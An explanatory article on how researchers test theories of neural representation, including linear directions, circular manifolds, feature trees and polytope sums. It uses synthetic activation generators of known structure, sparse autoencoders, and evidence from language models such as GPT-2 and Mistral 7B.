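# Testing theories of neural representation with synthetic networks of known structure

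## Why theories of representation are tested on artificial networks

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers at each layer, and computes its output from these lists. Theories of neural representation describe how the numbers carry information about the input. In one theory, each piece of information has its own fixed direction in the space of possible lists. In others, information lies along curved shapes or in nested hierarchies. Researchers test these theories both on real networks, mostly language models (networks trained to predict text), and on artificial data and networks whose structure they chose.

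Artificial networks let researchers check a theory of representation against a known structure, which they can't do with real networks. A researcher can record every number inside a language model, but there is no answer key for what the numbers stand for. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call this missing knowledge a key challenge in improving the tools that extract information from networks. If a tool that assumes fixed directions returns a jumble, a researcher can't tell from the jumble whether the tool is poor or the theory behind it is false.

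### Activations, features and superposition

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. A list of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers disagree about what form a feature takes in the activation vector, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature loosely, as some geometric structure in activation space that goes along with a concept and affects the network's behaviour.

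The linear representation hypothesis gives that structure its simplest form. Each feature *i* has one fixed direction *dᵢ*, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions:

$$a \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The weight *fᵢ* is the strength of the feature on the current input. The sum is sparse, meaning that most weights are zero on any one input, just as most sentences don't mention a dog. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak version, which covers only some. They find good support for the weak version, including experiments where adding a single direction to the activations changes a model's behaviour as expected. They also list several kinds of representation that a single direction describes badly, which count against the strong version.

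A space of *m* dimensions can contain at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than *m* features must let some of their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Overlap causes interference, because reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active. Interference stays low when features are sparse, because overlapping features are then rarely active together.

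Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, which has two features in a layer that holds a single number. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability *p* and otherwise off (0), and the layer stores the first minus the second, *h* = *f₁* − *f₂*. A positive *h* means the first feature is on, a negative *h* means the second is on, and zero is read as both off. This reading fails only when both are on, which also gives zero and happens with probability *p*². Each feature has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the reading recovers a fraction 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of that variance, or about 0.99 when each feature is on once in a hundred inputs. A linear reading, which can only multiply *h* by a constant and add another, never recovers more than half, however rare the features are.

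That layer certainly contains both features, but a linear readout loses half of each. In a real network, where nobody knows what the layer contains, researchers could easily mistake the same score for evidence that the features were absent.

Whether language models use superposition is unsettled. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Shi and colleagues point out that two perpendicular directions, rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, produce the same mixed responses without overlapping. Barez and colleagues note that methods designed to undo superposition can return interpretable features from networks without superposition, so the results of these methods are ambiguous whether or not they find such features.

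### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier or regression, trained on labeled examples, that predicts a named property from a network's activations. To probe for French, a researcher collects activation vectors *a* from French and other text, then fits weights *v* and a constant *c* so that *v*·*a* + *c* predicts whether the text is French. Probes can find only the properties that somebody thought to label. A successful probe shows only that the property can be predicted from the activations. To show that the network uses this information, a researcher has to change the activations and see how the output changes.

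A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active hidden units, which researchers call latents. An encoder computes the latent values *z* from the activation vector *a*, and a decoder computes a reconstruction *â* from the latents:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

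ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the matrices *W* and the constants *b*. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the decoder direction of one latent. If the linear representation hypothesis is true and training has gone well, these columns should match the network's feature directions.

Training lowers a loss with two parts:

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

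The first part is the reconstruction loss. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the latent values, and λ sets its weight. Researchers actually want to minimize L0, the average number of latents active on one input. But as Barez and colleagues explain, L0 changes in jumps and has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its gradient can't guide training. Some later SAEs have no penalty and keep only the few largest latents on each input.

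A small example shows the full pass. Shi and colleagues place three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The SAE in this example has these directions as its encoder rows and decoder columns, with all constants zero and λ = 0.1.

If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation vector is (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, and the decoder returns (2, 0). The reconstruction is perfect, so the loss is just the penalty of 0.2.

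When the second feature is also present with strength 1, the activation vector becomes (1.5, 0.87), and the encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Only the first latent fires, at 1.5 instead of 2, so the SAE does not detect the second feature. The squared error is 0.75 and the loss is 0.9, even though every direction in this SAE is correct.

An SAE can lower that loss by learning a direction that matches no real feature. A single latent pointing along (0.87, 0.5), halfway between the first direction and the reverse of the third, rebuilds (1.5, 0.87) exactly with a value of 1.73, at a loss of 0.17. The true description, with strengths of 2 and 1 on the two real features, also rebuilds the vector exactly, but its penalty brings the loss to 0.3. If the two features often occur together, this difference can push training toward a latent that stands for the pair. An SAE can thus have good reconstruction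 and low L0 but wrong directions, and nobody would notice without knowing the true features.

### Testing a method and testing a theory

Artificial data come with a known correct answer. A generator samples activations or inputs from a structure fixed in advance, called the ground truth, and a recovery test compares what a method found with that structure. People use such data for two purposes, which are easy to confuse because both use the same tools.

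One purpose is to test a method while assuming the theory is true. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a large generator in which the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction, and trained several kinds of SAE on its output. They call this a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails on the data it was designed for is unlikely to work on a language model. None of the SAEs recovered the features perfectly. Researchers often attribute poor SAE results on language models to the possibility that the linear hypothesis may not quite hold there, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the hypothesis.

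That reply is partly right. If SAEs do badly even when the hypothesis is true, their doing badly on a language model is weak evidence against it. But the experiment assumed the hypothesis throughout, so it could not have shown that the hypothesis is true of language models. In a real network, the method and the theory may both be at fault. Success in a recovery test is also limited evidence. Shi and colleagues note that it establishes recovery only for the chosen generator, and that applying the conclusion to a trained network requires checking that network's own features and statistics, which are unknown.

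The other purpose is to test theories against one another. Here a researcher builds one artificial model for each theory, runs the same procedure on all of them and on a real network, and asks which model behaves most like the real thing. The comparison needs a signature, a measurable pattern that a theory predicts and that anyone can look for in a real network without knowing its true features. How strongly a signature *S* favours theory *A* over theory *B* depends on the ratio

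$$\frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(S \mid B)}$$

A pattern that two rival models produce about equally often can't show which is right, however closely it matches the real network. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on their synthetic data, which has linear features, show several quirks known from SAEs trained on language models. One is that the SAEs with the best reconstructions don't have the best latents. Linear features are therefore enough to produce these quirks, but curved features might produce them too. Until someone tests that, the resemblance is little evidence about which theory is right.

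### From planted images to planted activations

Both purposes appear in a neuroscience paper much older than language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field proposed that the visual cortex describes each image as a sum of a few elements from a large set. Their learning algorithm, an ancestor of the SAE, balanced reconstruction error against sparsity. They first ran it on artificial images made of known parts: single pixels, then striped gratings, then small overlapping patches of stripes. It recovered the parts in all three cases.

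Olshausen and Field trained a model to reconstruct patches of nature photographs faithfully from a sparse set of elements, then compared the learned elements with measurements of real cells. The elements were small, oriented patches of light and dark, like the preferred stimuli of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. On average, each element covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, compared with about 1.5 for the cells, and was 1.3 times as long as it was wide, compared with about 2 for the cells. The match was persuasive because a rival principle, principal components analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gave patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly resembled no known cell. Olshausen and Field claimed only that sparseness and faithful reconstruction are sufficient to produce the main spatial properties of these cells, and they expected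 other algorithms built on similar principles to do as well.

Recovery tests became routine in signal processing. Researchers drew a random set of directions (a "dictionary"), combined a few of them to make each artificial signal, added noise, and counted how many of the directions an algorithm recovered.

The idea reached language model research in 2022, when Sharkey and colleagues at the AI research company Conjecture published an interim report on artificial activations. They drew twice as many random feature directions as there were dimensions, and made some features more frequent than others and some likely to occur together. They then summed these directions to make activations, and trained a plain SAE on them with an L1 penalty. To score it, they took each true direction's highest cosine similarity to any learned direction (1 for a perfect match, 0 for perpendicular) and averaged these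 values. The SAE recovered the planted directions almost completely, which slightly surprised them because they had thought it might learn directions that reconstructed the activations well but matched the true directions poorly. This did happen when the penalty was too weak. Recovery was good for penalty weights from roughly 0.03 to 0.3, and remained good in SAEs with up to eight times as many latents as there were features.

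The team then tried to apply their method to a real network. They needed signs of success that required no ground truth, and found three on the artificial data. Latents that never fire begin to appear when the SAE is too large or the penalty is too strong. The loss stays flat over a range of penalties near the right setting. SAEs of different sizes agree on their directions when the smaller one has the right number of latents. The team looked for the same signs in a six-layer language model trained on Wikipedia, reasoning that the plots should look alike if the artificial data were a good model of the real data.

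They looked quite different. Even the largest SAEs had no dead latents, the loss showed no clear peaks, and SAEs of different sizes often learned different directions. The report lists several possible reasons. The SAEs may have been too small or trained too briefly. The generator may have been unrealistic, since it had no background noise, only modest superposition and perhaps the wrong correlations. The theory itself may also be wrong, since a real feature might be spread over a range of directions instead of having a single one. With only one artificial model to compare, there was no way to tell which of these caused the mismatch. In a later comment, Sharkey strongly suspected undertraining and regretted a tentative estimate that the small model held more than 100,000 features, which many readers had taken too seriously.

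In 2023, following the recovery result, two teams, one supervised by Sharkey and one at the AI company Anthropic, used SAEs of this kind on language models, and the method spread. The comparison of artificial with real behaviour attracted less attention. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso returned to it at the end of their 2026 paper, suggesting that researchers build synthetic models under different representation hypotheses and compare SAE training on them with SAE training on language models. They named two alternatives to build first, one in which features fill curved manifolds and one in which activations are blends of points within many-sided solids.

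Training behaviour can be observed in both synthetic networks and language models. Nobody can score an SAE's directions against the true features of a language model, but anyone can measure how the SAE's loss falls or how many latents die during training. But these curves also depend on settings that no theory fixes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that they do not know how many features a language model has, or how strongly those features correlate or overlap. A linear model could therefore miss the real curves because its settings are wrong, while a manifold model with enough adjustable settings could be tuned to fit them.

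The order of the work matters. Researchers first need to state each theory precisely enough that a program can sample from it. "Features are curved" is too vague until someone specifies which curves, in how many dimensions, and how several of them combine in one activation vector. Researchers then build a generator or a network for each theory and run the recovery test, which shows how far the method can be trusted when the answer is known. Watching how the method trains on each model and looking for signatures is worthwhile only after this test. The next step is to run the same procedure on control data without the structure in question, because a signature that also appears there is not evidence for any of the theories. Researchers decide about the real network last, and two theories may fit it equally well.

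## Stating each theory so that it can be built

A researcher turning a theory of representation into a program that samples activation vectors has to decide what one feature contributes to the vector, what values the feature can take, which features can be active together, and how their contributions combine. Almost all the theories below add the contributions. They differ in the shape of a single contribution and in how the contributions depend on one another. The statement of each theory must also rule out some sets of activations, because a theory that fits every possible set can't be tested.

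### Sparse sums of directions

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) and *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) use the same formal version of the linear representation hypothesis. It keeps the weighted sum of directions *dᵢ* with strengths *fᵢ*, but limits the sum to a set *S* of at most *k* active features. Every direction has length 1. For a layer with *m* dimensions and *n* features, the definition also requires that *n* is far larger than *m*, that any two directions are nearly perpendicular (|*dᵢ*·*dⱼ*| ≤ ε for some small ε), and that *k* is far smaller than *n*. To sample a vector, a program picks *S*, draws a strength *fᵢ* for each member and adds up the scaled directions.

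The definition rules out activations that need more than *k* directions, and pairs of features that point almost the same way. It does not restrict how the features' strengths vary together. A program could draw *f₁* and *f₂* independently, or tie them so that *f₁*² + *f₂*² = 1. Both satisfy the definition, but the second traces a circle. To exclude circles, the theory needs a further condition, that each strength is a separate variable with its own meaning. Researchers usually assume this condition without writing it down.

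### Sums of manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, replace each direction with a shape:

$$a = \sum_{i \in S} \big(\gamma_i(\theta_i)\, V_i + b_i\big)$$

Here θ*ᵢ* is the feature's value, such as a time of day. The function γ*ᵢ* turns that value into a point on a smooth shape in *kᵢ* dimensions, the matrix *Vᵢ* places those dimensions inside the layer, and *bᵢ* shifts the result. For a circle, θ is an angle and γ(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ). A circle has one intrinsic dimension, since one number fixes a point on it, but it takes up two dimensions of the layer. Superposition occurs when the *kᵢ* add up to more than *m*. Bhalla and colleagues analyse this model without claiming that networks satisfy it.

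In the manifold form, an active feature's contribution must lie on the feature's shape. If the shape is a circle, the contribution never falls at the centre.

A feature that looks two-dimensional might be two one-dimensional features plotted together. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) therefore require a true multi-dimensional feature to be irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts *x* and *y* that are statistically independent, so that *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*), as latitude and longitude might be. It is also reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it is a mixture of two cases that never occur together, one of which has fewer dimensions. For example, a set of on-off features for dog breeds is a mixture because only one is on at a time.

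Real data never meet these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure two quantities. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, and it is zero for independent parts. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fall in a thin band around any single line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

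### Trees of features

In a hierarchical code, a specific feature is active only when its parent is. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) derives a geometry for such codes from how a language model predicts the next word. The model has an output vector *g*(*y*) for each word *y*, and the log-odds between two words are the dot product of the final activation with the difference of their output vectors.

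Suppose that adding a vector ℓ<sub>animal</sub> to the activation makes animal words likelier. If it stands for "animal" and nothing more, it should leave the odds of "dog" against "eagle" unchanged. That requires ℓ<sub>animal</sub>·(*g*(dog) − *g*(eagle)) = 0, so every animal word has the same dot product with ℓ<sub>animal</sub>. Park and colleagues use this common value to set the length of each concept's vector, then prove that

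$$\ell_{\text{parent}} \perp (\ell_{\text{child}} - \ell_{\text{parent}})$$

A child's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement perpendicular to the parent's vector. The difference between any two children's vectors is therefore also perpendicular to the parent's vector, so moving from mammal to bird does not change how strongly the activation represents "animal".

A generator for this theory stores one refinement *u<sub>c</sub>* for each concept *c* and samples

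$$a = \sum_{c \in S} f_c\, u_c, \qquad c \in S \Rightarrow \text{parent}(c) \in S$$

It can never produce a bird that is not an animal. Costa and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which features at different levels of the tree are always perpendicular, even in unrelated branches. Each level then has its own subspace, and the dimensions of these subspaces add up to at most *m*. Superposition can therefore occur only between features at the same level.

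Park and colleagues tested their prediction on the language model Gemma-2B, using 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. The cosine between parent and refinement was close to zero, and it was far from zero when they replaced the parent with a random category. But it was also close to zero after they shuffled the output vectors among the words, so the vectors no longer matched the words' meanings. We can see why in a simplified case where each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. A random subset of the parent's words has the same expected average as the whole set, so the refinement and its dot product with the parent both average to zero.

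Park and colleagues removed this effect by estimating each category's vector from a separate random 70 percent of its words. The real vectors stayed perpendicular, while the shuffled ones had cosines of around −0.2. The theory does not predict that arbitrary pairs of concepts are perpendicular. Kiho Park, replying to critics, measured a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy, neither of which is the other's parent.

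The result concerns only the final layer, after a transformation that gives the output vectors equal variance in every direction. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports similar geometry averaged over layers. Parent and child vectors have a cosine of about 0.72, the refinement is roughly perpendicular to the parent, and the refinements of siblings have a cosine of about −0.30. The first two findings imply that a typical refinement is about 0.96 times as long as the parent's vector. Someone building a hierarchical generator can use these values instead of guessing.

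Perpendicular refinements can arise from word co-occurrence, without any mechanism for handling hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from the observation that words close together in WordNet's tree appear near each other in text more often. Nava and Wyart assume that this tendency depends only on tree distance, and analyse word2vec, an older method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence counts. They prove that the leading directions of variance first separate the broad branches, such as plants from animals, and then split each branch more finely. The same pattern appeared in word2vec vectors and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. On this account, the approximate orthogonality that Park and colleagues found is real but is a by-product of word statistics, so it doesn't show that a model uses the tree.

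### The days of the week in three forms

The days of the week show how far apart the theories can be. In the linear form, each day has a direction of its own, which in seven dimensions could be

- Monday = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- Tuesday = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

and so on. Every pair of days is equally far apart, so the vectors contain no trace of the order of the week.

In the manifold form, the days lie on a circle at steps of 360/7 degrees:

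- Monday = (1, 0)
- Tuesday = (0.62, 0.78)
- Wednesday = (−0.22, 0.97)
- Sunday = (0.62, −0.78)

Two numbers are enough for all seven days. There is also room between them, and (0.90, 0.43) would be midnight between Monday and Tuesday.

For the hierarchical form, suppose that "day" splits into weekdays and weekend days, and these split into single days. The first coordinate stands for "day", the second is 1 for the weekend and −1 for weekdays, and each day then has a coordinate of its own. The first five of the nine coordinates are:

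- Saturday = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)
- Sunday = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- Monday = (1, −1, 0, 0, 1, …)

The vector for "weekend" is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …). It is perpendicular to the refinement that turns it into "Saturday", as Park and colleagues require.

| | Separate directions | Circle | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, Monday and Tuesday | 0 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Cosine, Monday and Friday | 0 | −0.90 | 0.67 |
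| Cosine, Sunday and Monday | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Variance between days that fits in the best plane | 33% | 100% | 66% |

Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but belong to different branches of the tree. The last row shows how flat each arrangement is. Seven separate directions vary equally in six dimensions around their average, so a plane can capture at most a third of the variance.

### Sums of polytopes

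Fel and colleagues propose a fourth form, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It takes its name from the Minkowski sum of two sets, which contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. The sets here are convex polytopes, the many-sided solids that generalize triangles and pyramids. Each polytope has a few corner points *pᵢⱼ*, called archetypes, and an active feature contributes a weighted average of them:

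$$a = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j w_{ij}\, p_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

The representation of an image patch showing a rabbit might combine a point near the "rabbit" corner of an animal polytope with a point in a position polytope and another in a depth polytope. This form limits a feature's strength because the point can't go past the corner, whereas the linear form lets a feature grow without limit along its direction.

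The motivation for the hypothesis comes from attention, the step in which a transformer network gathers information from other parts of its input. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that are positive and sum to one, so its output lies inside the polytope spanned by those vectors. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads, which is a good reason to expect sums of polytopes after an attention step. But the vectors being averaged change with every input, so attention does not imply the fixed set of archetypes that the hypothesis requires.

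Fel and colleagues describe their evidence from DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabeled images, as preliminary. Straight lines between two activation vectors soon left the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed in it. A curved manifold could also produce this result. Weighted averages of ten archetypes per image reconstructed the image's activations with less error than an SAE with 32,000 latents, but this comparison favours the archetypes because they can differ from image to image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images.

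Even with perfect data, a researcher may not be able to recover the polytopes. Fel and colleagues prove that different collections of polytopes can have the same sum. A regular hexagon, for instance, is the sum of three line segments and also of two opposite triangles. If the builder used the triangles, an SAE that finds the segments could therefore score poorly on a recovery test, even though its answer is equally valid. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to resolve the ambiguity.

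### Single neurons and coded magnitudes

The theory that features align with single neurons is the linear form with each direction *dᵢ* fixed in advance as a coordinate axis, with a 1 for one neuron and 0 for the rest. A layer with *m* neurons then has at most *m* features, with no overlap or superposition. Of the theories here, only this one would fail if the activation space were rotated. Under the linear form, an SAE would do equally well on rotated data, so testing for neuron alignment requires examining the axes themselves. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found directions spread over many neurons.

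In a magnitude code, the size of a contribution determines what it means. One such code stores a sequence of symbols *s₁*, *s₂*, … by shrinking each successive contribution by a factor β:

$$a = d_{s_1} + \beta\, d_{s_2} + \beta^2 d_{s_3} + \dots$$

If two symbols have directions A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the second symbol in a sequence is scaled by β = 0.1, the sequences AA, AB, BA and BB become (1.1, 0), (1, 0.1), (0.1, 1) and (0, 1.1). These points lie on a straight line in that order, so the second symbol alternates between A and B along the line. No linear readout with a single threshold can recover the second symbol, but a program that first subtracts the larger contribution can. The linear form requires a direction to mean the same thing at every strength, so it excludes this code. Researchers have found codes of this kind in small recurrent networks trained to copy sequences.

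### Circular features in trained models

The work of Engels and colleagues on days and months is the best-known evidence for the manifold form. They reasoned that an SAE trained on a circular feature would learn many similar directions around the circle, so they grouped latents whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and projected the result onto its principal components. In GPT-2, a small language model, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. Days and months also formed circles in the larger Mistral 7B.

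The three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on a combined score for irreducibility. The group for days had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. For comparison, seven equally common points spaced evenly on a circle would have a mixture index of 2/7 (0.29), and seven separate switches would have one of 6/7 (0.86).

A picture in which the days of the week form an ordered circle does not by itself show that the model represents them on a circle. Seven perpendicular directions, one for each day, also form a regular heptagon in the right order when projected onto a suitably chosen plane. A linear probe trained to place the days on a circle can therefore succeed even when the model's code is not circular. Researchers also need to know whether the plane holds most of what the model represents about the day, and whether the model uses that plane.

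Engels and colleagues tested the second point with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 versions correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. The team trained a probe to find the circle within the top five principal components of the activations on the word for the day. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle, set everything outside the circle's plane to its average, and measured how far the model's preference shifted toward the new answer. In early layers, the shift was almost as large as when they replaced the entire activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day.

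That result counts against separate directions, because if later layers read seven perpendicular directions linearly, a single plane would carry only about a third of the full effect. The team also moved the activation to points all over the plane and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right, so a model can have a circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

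The days in these experiments form seven clusters, but a continuous circle should also have points between them. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very late on Monday", the activations shifted along the circle toward Tuesday. Bhalla and colleagues found other curved arrangements in Llama-3.1-8B, including one for colours, and the model's outputs changed smoothly as they moved activations from one value to the next. It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret, and did not know whether few exist or their method had missed them.

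### Where the curves come from

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. For days of the year, for example, the distance wraps around at New Year. They first assume a continuous one-to-one correspondence between values and representation directions. The representation then has the same topology as the feature, so a cyclic feature is represented as a loop and a timeline as a curve with two ends.

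Their second assumption is that for nearby values, cosine similarity falls as distance grows, in the same way everywhere on the feature. From this they prove that the length of any path along the manifold is a constant multiple of the length of the corresponding path in the feature. A researcher can therefore recover the feature's distances, up to that constant, by measuring along the manifold, even though straight-line distances may be badly distorted.

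The theory permits many shapes, and Modell and colleagues suggest that networks tend to form curved ones because later layers read activations linearly. If the seven days lay on a straight line, no linear readout with one threshold could pick out Wednesday alone. On the circle, the dot product with Wednesday's vector is 1 for Wednesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 works. A curve that bends through more dimensions lets a linear readout compute more functions. Consistent with this, the circles of days and months in Mistral 7B look flat but also bend through a third dimension.

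Modell and colleagues compared path lengths along the manifold with distances between feature values for three features. For dates, in text embeddings from OpenAI, path length correlated at 0.97 with distance around the calendar. The fit for colours was weaker. For years in GPT-2, the order was nearly perfect but the distances did not match, because recent years lay further apart. A logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, raised the correlation to 0.99. They chose that scale after the plain one had failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Their method depends on guessing the right distance for each feature, which they say would be hard for something like emotions.

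Word statistics could also explain why the days of the week form a circle, much as they explain trees in Nava and Wyart's account. Suppose that how often two days appear together depends only on how many steps apart they are in the weekly cycle, and falls with each step. The 7 × 7 table of these values then has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors. The first eigenvector is constant, and the next two are cos(2π*j*/7) and sin(2π*j*/7), where *j* numbers the days. These two give the coordinates of points on a circle. The same method of making word vectors therefore produces a circle when closeness in text follows a cycle, and hierarchical splits when it follows a tree.

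### How the theories nest

Several of these theories contain others as special cases. A ray is a straight one-dimensional manifold, so Bhalla and colleagues recover the linear form by making every shape a ray. A line segment from zero to a maximum strength is a polytope with two corners, so a linear code with limited strengths is a special case of the Minkowski form. The tree is a sparse sum of directions with a rule about which directions can be active together. The polytopes are also sums of directions, one for each corner, with weights that add up to one.

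A set of directions can also reproduce a curve, exactly or approximately. Three directions 120 degrees apart can represent every point on a circle exactly, with at most two active at once. If only one can be active at a time, *n* evenly spaced directions leave a squared error of at most sin²(π/*n*) of the vector's squared length, which is 19 percent for seven directions and 2.4 percent for twenty. The number of directions needed grows quickly with the shape's intrinsic dimension, but it remains finite for any level of error.

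These imitations break the condition that directions be nearly perpendicular, since neighbours among the twenty have a cosine of 0.95. A standard SAE doesn't enforce that condition, so it can cover a circle with similar latents and still reach a low loss. A researcher therefore can't tell from good reconstruction whether the features are directions or manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE which reconstructs well must preserve the geometry either way, and that the open question is how its latents divide that geometry.

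### What a discriminating prediction looks like

Nesting limits what evidence can do. Suppose theory *A* is a special case of theory *B*, as rays are of manifolds. Any signature *S* that *A* can produce, *B* can produce too, with the right settings. Only a pattern that *A* rules out can count strongly between them, and it counts against *A*. Evidence in favour of *A* has to come from *B*'s flexibility. If ψ stands for *B*'s settings, such as the number of curved features and their sizes, then

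$$P(S \mid B) = \int P(S \mid B, \psi)\, p(\psi)\, d\psi$$

A theory that spreads its probability over many outcomes assigns little to each, so a narrower theory gains support when its specific prediction comes true. This holds only if researchers fixed the range of settings *p*(ψ) before seeing the results. The signature also has to be a property of the activations or of the model's behaviour, because a property of one SAE's latents may reflect how that SAE divided up the space.

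The share of variance in the last row of the table meets these requirements, and it can be measured in a real network using only examples labeled by day. One plane can contain not much more than a third of the variance between days if their directions are nearly perpendicular and equal in length, but all of it if the days lie on a flat circle. The bends that Modell and colleagues found would lower the circle's share, so a researcher should state in advance how much bending the manifold theory allows.

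Points between the days can distinguish a circle from a polytope. Halfway from Monday to Tuesday, an arc passes through (0.90, 0.43), at distance 1 from the centre, while the straight edge of a heptagon passes through (0.81, 0.39), at distance 0.90. A shift toward Tuesday, like the one Engels and colleagues saw, fits both shapes, and only the distance from the centre can tell them apart. The two distances differ by 10 percent, so noise could easily hide the difference.

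Steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output, is a weaker test. Fel and colleagues expect that, under the Minkowski form, the effect stops growing once the activation reaches an archetype, and they suggest this could explain why strong steering often stops working. But networks rescale their activations before most computations, which would limit the effect of a long vector under the linear form too.

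*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) derives a test that separates linear features from circular ones, based on how a small change in each moves an activation. When the strength of a linear feature changes, its contribution to the activation moves along the feature's own direction. For a feature on a circle around the origin, a small change in angle moves the contribution at right angles to itself. Projecting an activation onto the directions in which it can move (its tangent space) should therefore keep the linear features and remove the circular ones. Mackey and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 53, which it did with two circles, and to reproduce a sparse list of eight numbers. The projection barely affected the network's reproduction of the list but reduced its addition to chance. Keeping only the part of the activation that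 the projection removed had the opposite effect.

The test works less well if a circular feature also varies in strength. Changing the strength moves the contribution along its own direction, as it does for a linear feature, so the projection keeps that change. Engels and colleagues found this variation in the GPT-2 features, which they describe as closer to cones than to circles.

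## Sampling activations from a chosen code

The simplest test object is a set of artificial activation vectors with no network behind them. A program samples each vector from a code that the researcher has fixed, and an SAE or another recovery method receives the vectors as if a layer had produced them. Many generators of this kind have fewer than ten features, which fire independently. SynthSAEBench, the generator that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built to compare types of SAE, has 16,384. It samples from the linear form, with a tree that restricts which features can occur together:

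$$a = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

The directions *dᵢ* and the bias vector *b* are the same for every sample, so the program draws only the strengths *fᵢ*, most of which are zero. It first draws which features fire, then how strongly, and then removes the firings that the tree forbids.

### Directions and their overlap

To make a direction, the program draws one normally distributed number for each dimension and divides the resulting vector by its length. It can then push the directions apart by gradient descent on the sum of their squared dot products, with a penalty that keeps their lengths near 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the remaining overlap by the mean maximum absolute cosine similarity:

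$$\rho_{mm} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j \neq i} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

This measure averages each feature's overlap with its closest neighbour over all *n* features. It is 0 for perpendicular directions and 0.5 for three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane.

The standard SynthSAEBench model has 768 dimensions and an overlap of about 0.15, nearly the same as random directions would give. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036, so most pairs are almost perpendicular. But each feature can overlap with 16,383 others, and the largest of that many random cosines is usually about four standard deviations from zero.

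About 34 features are active on an average sample, with strengths of 4 to 5. Their small random overlaps add up to interference, which gives a typical reading of √34 × 4.9 × 0.036, or about 1, along the direction of an absent feature. A present feature gives a reading of 4 or 5, so the two cases are usually easy to tell apart.

Features overlap less as the number of dimensions increases. With 262,144 features in 4,096 dimensions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured an overlap below 0.08, which they take as support for the idea that real networks could use extreme superposition. The measurement shows that this many features can fit with little overlap, but a real network might not represent that many.

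### Which features fire

Concept frequencies in natural data tend to follow power laws, with a few common concepts and many rare ones. The generator therefore gives the feature of rank *i* a firing probability *pᵢ* proportional to *i*<sup>−α</sup> (a Zipfian distribution), then rescales the probabilities to a chosen range. In the standard model, α is 0.5 and the probabilities run from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest.

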